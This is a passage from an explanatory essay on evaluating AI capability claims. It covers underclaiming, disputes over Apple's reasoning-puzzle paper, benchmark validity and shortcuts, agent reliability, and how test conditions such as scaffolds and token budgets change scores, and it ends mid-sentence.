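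Even if the argument is sound, it implies very little about what a model will do. Suppose a translation program has built up a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and uses it for every sentence. By this definition, the program still has no access to meaning, however good its translations are. The argument is therefore no reason to expect bad translations, or bad results on any other task that takes place entirely in text. It also supports no strong prediction about models that learn partly from images or from labels people have attached to data.

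Other researchers nevertheless cited Bender and Koller's paper as a finding about performance. Utama and colleagues cited it to support the claim that models succeed on language tasks by exploiting biased patterns in the data, which is a claim about how particular models behave. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it to motivate a new training technique. But their technique still used only text, so if Bender and Koller are right, it could not have solved the problem. The citation makes sense only if Bender and Koller had found a fixable fault in recent models.

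To conclude that a model will do a task badly because it has no access to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, one must also assume that the task can't be done well without such access. For tasks in text, researchers can test whether models do them well. Whether good performance would amount to understanding is a separate question about what a test measures.

### Test sets built from a model's own errors

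Researchers sometimes build a test mostly or entirely from questions that a model got wrong. People write questions, see the model's answers immediately and try to find ones it gets wrong. This is a good way to discover weaknesses, but it makes the model's percentage score almost meaningless. Suppose a model answers 9,900 out of 10,000 questions correctly. It will score 0% on a test made from its 100 failures, but a model with 5,000 failures would also score 0% on a test made from its own. Models similar to the one used to build the test will tend to do badly on it as well, because they share many of the same errors.

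The same method would make people look incompetent. Careful readers often disagree about questions of language for legitimate reasons, so even an expert will sometimes give a different answer from the majority. Bowman points out that someone could build a test from those cases, and the expert would score zero.

In 2020, Nie and colleagues published a test made up of examples that models had gotten wrong, and Bowman found papers that cited its results without mentioning how it was built. Talmor and colleagues, for example, used the results to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Such a test can show that a model sometimes mishandles negation. It can't show that models ignore negation, because it leaves out the cases they get right. Zouhar and colleagues avoided this mistake by attaching a warning to their collection of mistranslated inputs.

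### Two arguments for harm

Bowman thinks that underclaiming does more damage than ordinary inaccuracy. One argument concerns organisations that already use the technology:

1. A system can be useful to the organisation that runs it and harmful to other people, as when software for screening job applications saves time but discriminates.
2. Some researchers respond by stressing that such systems do not work or do not understand language, in the hope of discouraging their use.
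3. The organisation sees for itself that the system does what it wants.
4. It therefore stops trusting these researchers, and ignores them when they correctly report the discrimination.

The first three steps are plausible, but Bowman gives no example of an organisation that stopped listening for this reason. A specific finding, such as evidence that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, might persuade even a satisfied customer. The argument is most convincing when the criticism is sweeping, such as "it does not understand language", and the customer's experience seems to contradict it.

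Bowman's other argument concerns more capable systems in the future. He assumes that language technology will keep improving, and that this will cause upheavals in education, medicine and law and make surveillance and misinformation more effective. Some researchers also fear catastrophes from highly capable systems. Preparing for any of this requires technical research and new rules, which take a long time. People will start early enough only if they know what current systems can do and believe that progress is real, and underclaims make both less likely.

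This argument holds even if the fears are unjustified. If they rest on a misunderstanding of the technology, Bowman argues, correcting it would free the money for other uses and reduce the risk of needless regulation. In 2021 Bowman expected the upheavals to take "many years or decades". Five years later models were proving famous conjectures, which suggests there was less time to prepare than most people assumed. But Bowman does not measure how much pessimistic papers delay preparation, and many other things also influence public opinion.

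### Objections

Underclaiming is worth correcting even though hype has far more money and reach behind it. Companies pay to publicise their models' successes, and no comparable industry advertises failures, so a researcher with limited time might reasonably correct press releases first. Bowman agrees that hype is probably worst in corporate publicity and the media. But researchers have more control over their own papers than over a company's marketing, and the same checks on evidence catch both overclaiming and underclaiming. The two errors do not cancel out, because different people may believe them. Reports of failure can also reach a large public, as one from Apple did in 2025.

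Underestimating a diagnostic model loses a hospital some benefit, but overestimating it may injure patients. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before using the model, but it does not justify publishing an estimate that is too low. Readers can add their own margin of safety, and they will make it too large if the author has already added one without telling them. When the ability is dangerous, such as skill in designing pathogens, underestimating it is the riskier mistake.

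The weakest part of Bowman's case is the evidence of how often underclaiming happens. Ten papers from one part of one conference are a small sample, and Bowman selected the misleading citations as examples. These examples show that underclaiming occurred in respected publications, but not that it was common. The later surveys confirm that studies often test old models and that authors often generalise from them. Neither survey checked whether individual reports of failure were wrong about the best models of their time, so we still don't know how common underclaiming is.

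### A rule for describing failures

Bowman proposes a rule of thumb. Anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in its field;
- whether somebody deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

This rule would have required Linzen to say that the failing systems predated pretraining, and Talmor and colleagues to explain where their test questions came from. It would not have prevented the misuse of Bender and Koller's argument, since it covers only failures observed in a test.

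Bowman deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes. Developers usually make sure that a new model can still do what the old one could, so an old success probably still holds. Many people may be working to fix an old failure, which is a good reason to be more suspicious of old failures than of old successes. This reasoning doesn't help with a success that was described too broadly in the first place, such as "human parity" in translation, and Bowman accepts that a rule for successes could be useful too.

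### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a report of failure that reached well beyond the field. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty in small steps, and because standard mathematics problems may already be in a model's training data. There were four:

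- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Checker Jumping:** make two groups of coloured checkers swap places along a line.
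- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They had no tools and had to write out every move. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size of puzzle. A program checked the moves, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero once the puzzle was large enough. Shortly before that point, the models began to write less working, despite having plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

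The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper. Critics of the technology treated the paper as conclusive evidence that these models cannot really reason, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025).

#### Answers too long to write

Much of the dispute turned on the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution. Let M(n) be the smallest number of moves for n disks. Before the largest disk can move, all n − 1 smaller disks must be on the spare peg, which takes M(n − 1) moves. The largest disk then moves once, and the smaller ones need another M(n − 1) moves to get back on top of it:

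M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, put the cost of writing down a move at about ten tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
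| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

In the Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks, the model cannot fit the answer within the limit, even if it shows no working, so a failure at that size is not evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the results above 12 disks.

By Lawsen's account, the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors, The Decoder reports, and "obvious satire", in a passage quoted in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025). Its arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits. The original version assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected the limit to 12 or 13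 disks. The models failed well before that, so Lawsen then had to assume that they stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

Some evidence supports this. When Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its approach at nine disks. It said the list would be too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list without working through it. This would explain why models wrote out less reasoning on harder puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues had taken as a sign of a fundamental limit. Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they usually succeeded, but there were too few trials for a firm result.

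Shojaee and colleagues reply that they excluded tools because they wanted to examine the reasoning and not just obtain answers. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is a legitimate aim, but it limits the conclusion to what the models can do without tools.

#### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen's other main criticism was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted these unsolvable puzzles as failures. Their revised paper includes only the cases with fewer than six pairs.

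When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably solved those with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

#### Failures that remain

These replies do not explain all of the failures. With eight disks, the list of moves takes up only about 4% of the token limit, yet Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether length caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time from the current position. It still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often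 moved disks back and forth without making progress.

Errors seem to become more frequent as the stack grows, rather than occurring at a constant rate. A model that made one error every 40 or 50 moves would get through the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Randomness in how models choose their words does not explain the failures. When Shojaee and colleagues removed it from DeepSeek-R1, the model failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

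River Crossing with three pairs and a two-person boat can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by about the fourth. Neither of Lawsen's main criticisms applies here, because the puzzle is solvable and the answer is short. Lawrence Chan found that models do much better when the same puzzle appears under its familiar names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", which suggests that they partly recall the answer. Chan considers this finding the best point in the paper's favour. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, so the failure seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

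Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Chan argues this is because models already know the algorithm and struggle only to carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. Shojaee and colleagues responded with a second experiment on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again the algorithm made no meaningful difference. But the algorithm for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that backtracks from dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so the experiment is weak evidence that models cannot follow steps they are given.

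#### The paper under Bowman's rule

*The Illusion of Thinking* could have satisfied all three parts of the rule with one added sentence. Shojaee and colleagues name their models, and the puzzles were not built from the models' mistakes. The added sentence would have said that the models were close to the best available in June 2025, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 were already out.

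A reader who knew all this still couldn't tell whether the models had reached a fundamental barrier. That depends on whether the answer fits within the token limit, whether the puzzle has a solution, whether the model may write a program, and whether the grader distinguishes an illegal move from a decision to stop. Bowman's rule doesn't cover these test conditions. A fourth part would fill this gap by requiring the writer to state the conditions and confirm that success was possible under them.

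Lawrence Chan argues that even if no language model could ever write out thousands of moves without a mistake, this would not prove a general inability to reason, because people can't do it reliably either. Chan would write a script to produce 1,023 moves. The results do support the narrower claim that in mid-2025, several leading reasoning models working without tools could not reliably write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for eight or more disks, and some of them failed a solvable puzzle of 11 moves.

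### How quickly a failure goes out of date

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and its Tier 4 problems are research-level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

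Some of the earlier failures came from faults in the test. In one case, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a faulty grader had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That left 43, of which two are public and do not count towards the main score, according to systems-analysis.ru, so a score of 97.6% means 40 problems out of 41.

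Corrections cannot account for most of the rise, though. The first version had 48 scored problems, so a score of 5% meant solving two or three. Even if the best model at launch would have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 15 out of 41, or 37%, on the new version. The corrections therefore leave about 60 percentage points unexplained. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that across all tiers the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same.

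OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could in principle have helped its models. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of this. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had withheld, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In July 2025 it was accurate to say that the best models failed about 95% of this test. Fourteen months later the best model passed almost all of it. The whole rise on Tier 4 took less time than the delay in the medical survey, where the median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old. Other weaknesses may last longer. Two years after Jia and Liang's experiment, misleading sentences still lowered XLNet-Base's score by 20 points.

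The speed of this change creates a problem for the second part of Bowman's rule. An author can correctly write that a failing model is among the best available, but that may no longer be true by the time somebody cites the paper. If the author also gives the test date and exact model version, later readers can work out how old the failure is.

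## Whether a test measures the ability it names

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its makers described it as useful for probing "the informal reasoning ability of large language models". A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic, and much reasoning doesn't involve arithmetic. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) similarly consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

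Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it names, depends on the claim as well as the test. The same benchmark can have high validity for a narrow claim and low validity for a broad one, so a claim should go no further than the evidence connecting the test items to the ability.

Nobody can collect that evidence without first deciding what the ability is. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller that meaning links language to things outside it will not accept a text-only test of understanding, while someone with a looser definition will accept many. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of how to connect a test to an ability:

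- **Causal:** the ability must really exist in whoever takes the test, and differences in the ability must cause the differences in scores.
- **Inferential:** the evidence must support the particular conclusion that somebody draws from the score. The image of the bridge with several spans comes from this tradition.
- **Nomological:** an ability is defined by its place in a network of relations, such as which tasks it helps with and which other abilities accompany it. A test is valid if its scores show those relations.

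Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. The causal account requires models to have an inner attribute called "reasoning", but studies of their internals have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as addition. The inferential account does little to clarify what reasoning is. The nomological account can draw on theories of human abilities. In a leading one, reasoning includes continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning, and people who reason well tend to have good working memory. A benchmark of only number sequences would leave out most of this, a fault psychologists call construct underrepresentation.

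This theory describes people, which is a weakness because abilities may be related differently in language models. Freiesleben accepts this but would still start from the human theory, because readers understand "reasoning" in its human sense and draw conclusions accordingly. Developers therefore have a good reason to either test the ability in that sense or choose a narrower word.

### Coverage, agreement and prediction

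A valid test covers the ability it names. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

Two tests of reasoning should also rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and a test of reasoning should agree less closely with a test of something else (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysing 48 of them. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. These scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another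 at reasoning specifically.

Some overlap is to be expected, since human abilities are correlated too, and Desai and colleagues did not control for a general ability that might raise a model's scores on everything. Correlated abilities do not as easily explain why, in their comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

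A clear example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy followed their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a new model that looks less biased may just be better at reasoning. But bias benchmarks generally agree poorly with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things, so BBQ's poor agreement with the others does not prove that BBQ is the faulty one.

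Finally, a valid score predicts something outside the test. Comparing scores with results on real work checks this directly. Exams written for people need this check too, because marks that predict good practice among lawyers might not predict it among models.

### Success by a shortcut

A model can pass even a test with good coverage without having the ability the test names. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models that take images as well as text, then asked them the same questions again without the images. On a task about connected colours, all three models answered 0 every time and scored 51%. On a task about visible floors, they answered 3 every time and scored 43%.

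The models got these scores only because 0 and 3 were common answers in the answer key. Someone who saw only the 51% might conclude that the models could judge the scene correctly about half the time. A model that does have the images must score well above 51% before its result is evidence of what it sees.

Usually a shortcut explains only part of a score. *OmniVCBench* (2026) tests models on figures from biology papers, with six options per question, so guessing yields 16.7%. On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them, which is 40.6 and 18 points above chance. The images clearly helped, but much of the score also came from the wording of the questions, the model's knowledge of biology and possibly its memory of the papers.

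Text-only tests have the same problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without ever showing it the question:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

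MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four. It used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong options, which seems to have made the right answer easier to spot.

The experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not that models use it when they can read the question. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) adds that some of the success without the question takes skill, as when a model infers the missing question and then answers it.

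Removing the multiple-choice options avoids the dispute. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers, and a second model checked whether each one matched the reference answer. They compared answer matching and multiple choice with a reliable check of correctness, using one model's work on difficult mathematics problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26, mostly because the model got multiple-choice credit for problems it could not solve without the options. The change of format also altered the ranking of several models, so a ranking may depend on how models answer, even though rankings of image models held up on a new set of ImageNet pictures.

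### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers deal with such problems. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined the ability, chose its items, scored the answers and defended its claims.

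| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 21.8% |
| Disputed or unclear definition, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Items chosen because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% entirely, another 27.0% partly |
| No complete real-world tasks | over 90% |
| No comparison with similar benchmarks | 64.8% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |
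| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 46.6% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
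4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity, from the definition through to the final claim.

They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy the full checklist, and suggest that authors publish their answers with a reason for each item they skip.

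The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. And it records what authors wrote, which is only indirect evidence of validity. A benchmark can measure the ability it names even if nobody has argued that it does, but a developer who cites such a benchmark to support a broad claim will have to supply that argument.

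### Failure from an obstacle

Models can also fail a test of an ability they have. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. But babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They do expect things to fall, and they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

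Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This is close to what "capability" means when people apply it to models. They argue that AI researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence, but seldom ask whether its failure shows a lack of it. They describe three kinds of obstacle:

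- **Extra demands of the task.** *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that cannot answer a question about somebody's false belief in the required format, although the probabilities they assign to possible continuations may show that they track the belief.
- **Too little computation.** The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it may write out more reasoning.
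- **Interference inside the model.** A small network trained on a kind of arithmetic can develop a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because answers it memorised earlier get in the way.

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult cases of subject-verb agreement better than language models did. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the other nouns in between. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. With a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original scores were accurate, but they did not show that models were worse at this kind of grammar, because the two groups had been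 tested under different conditions.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which critics demand near-perfect accuracy from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a success merely because the model's method differs from a human one. A network that adds by a strange method can still add if the method works for any numbers, whereas one that has memorised a table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum missing from the table. The same standard applies to the models that always answered 0. Their method is worthless, whether or not it resembles a human one, because it would fail on a new set of questions with a different mix of answers.

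### "It has the ability but did not show it"

One objection to this way of thinking is that it can excuse any failure. When a model fails, its defender can name an obstacle, and if removing that obstacle changes nothing, name another. A claim of competence defended this way can never be proved wrong, so we learn nothing about the model from it.

Firestone's examples suggest a way to test whether something other than a missing ability explains a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. If the vocal tract were the only obstacle, Nim should have learned the grammar too, so his failure strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

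Firestone describes a similar result for machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network could not clearly beat chance after a million. The pictures were simple, poor eyesight did not explain the failures, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Because few other explanations remained, Firestone accepts that these networks lacked the ability.

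So a defender should name the obstacle in advance, remove it without making the rest of the task easier, and predict that the model will now succeed. If the model still fails, the defender can no longer use that obstacle to excuse the failure. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested answer length this way by asking for a few moves at a time, and length turned out not to be the whole explanation. Asking for a program instead is a less suitable test because it also removes the work of carrying out the steps.

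The method only works if both sides agree on what the ability includes. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces models to count positions, which they do badly without a tool. An experiment can show whether models recover when they no longer have to count, but not whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, which is a question of definition.

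### Can do it, or does it reliably

A model that has the ability, and has shown it, may still fail the same task tomorrow. Consider two AI agents that each complete 70% of their tasks on average. The steady agent always fails the same 30% of tasks. The erratic agent fails any task with probability 0.3, each time it tries. One run of each task cannot tell them apart, but five runs can:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
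|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 70% | 0.7⁵ = 17% |

The erratic agent can do almost every task, but almost none of them reliably. The steady agent can do fewer tasks, but its owner can find out which ones it fails and give those to somebody else. This helps only with tasks the owner has already tried. On five new tasks drawn at random, each agent has a 17% chance of completing all five.

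*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because its p is either 0 or 1 on every task. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. If p were estimated from only five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average, so using few runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

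Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out 24 that contained errors. The published study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier version, summarised in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

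Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent copes with changes such as a reworded request or a faulty tool, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents mostly coped with technical faults, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

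Accuracy and the reliability score have no common unit, so the claim that one rose faster than the other depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. Most models were also already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for improvement. The low consistency is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on how the measures were combined, but it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off the randomness in models' choice of words where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent.

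An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so reliability might improve without separate work as models become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but note that agents are far from always being right on realistic tasks. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time does shrink as accuracy rises. An agent that completes a task with probability 0.99 will complete it five times in a row 95% of the time.

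Users need more reliability from an agent when nobody checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can get a lot out of an erratic agent, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unattended needs to know how often the agent gets the same request right on every attempt, which a single run of a benchmark can't measure.

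## Test conditions that raise or lower a score

A change in test conditions can move a model's score much further than run-to-run variation does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark's makers ran the model with two scaffolds in 2026, its best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

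The table lists seven conditions, the mistake readers are likely to make when a report leaves one out, and what the report should state.

| Condition | Likely mistake if unstated | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and examples | Underrating a model that got an unsuitable prompt, or overrating the only one that got a tuned prompt | Full prompt, worked examples, how the evaluator chose them |
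| Scaffold and tools | Crediting or blaming the model for what the software did | Scaffold and version, tools, internet access, handling of memory |
| Reasoning effort and token budget | Taking a run that was cut short for a lack of ability | Effort setting, limits on tokens, time and cost, whether the score was still rising |
| Number of attempts | Taking success in any of several attempts for the usual success rate | Attempts per task, how they became one score |
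| Safeguards and refusals | Taking refusals for inability, or expecting the public product to match an unrestricted version | Whether safeguards were on, how many refusals, how they counted |
| Model version and provider | Applying the score to a different or degraded copy | Exact version, test date, provider, known serving details |
| Grader | Taking marking errors for the model's errors, or wrong answers for right ones | Marking method, grader version, agreement with human markers |

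### Prompt, scaffold and tools

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step added 1.5 points to its MMLU score in 2024. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message asking it to follow each project's conventions and write clean code. OpenAI disclosed the message in a footnote and said it had not optimised the wording for the test. But the launch post doesn't include a score from a run without the message, so readers can't tell how much the message changed the score.

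The two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember. Models like Astra write private reasoning before each move. ARC Prize's standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The other scaffold also keeps the private reasoning, and it summarises older material when the conversation gets too long. Neither setting gives the model any hint about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with both settings, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing about a sixth as much text.

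The effect of one condition can also depend on another. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort. With the other scaffold, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off.

More tools do not always raise a score. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with and without web search. Astra solved 49 with the web and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times, and GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, solved 21 with the web and 26 without. Each agent had only one run per condition, so chance could explain differences of this size.

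### Reasoning effort and token budget

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use, partly to control costs. If the limit is too low, the run ends while the model is still making progress. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. Even so, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10.

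The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI measures this as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. The 14-hour figure is probably less certain than the 2-hour one, because the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, according to one of its earlier posts.

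Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who kept the old 2.5 million limit would therefore underestimate both the latest models and the pace of progress.

Extra budget does not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical limits with larger ones and averaged the gains over six models:

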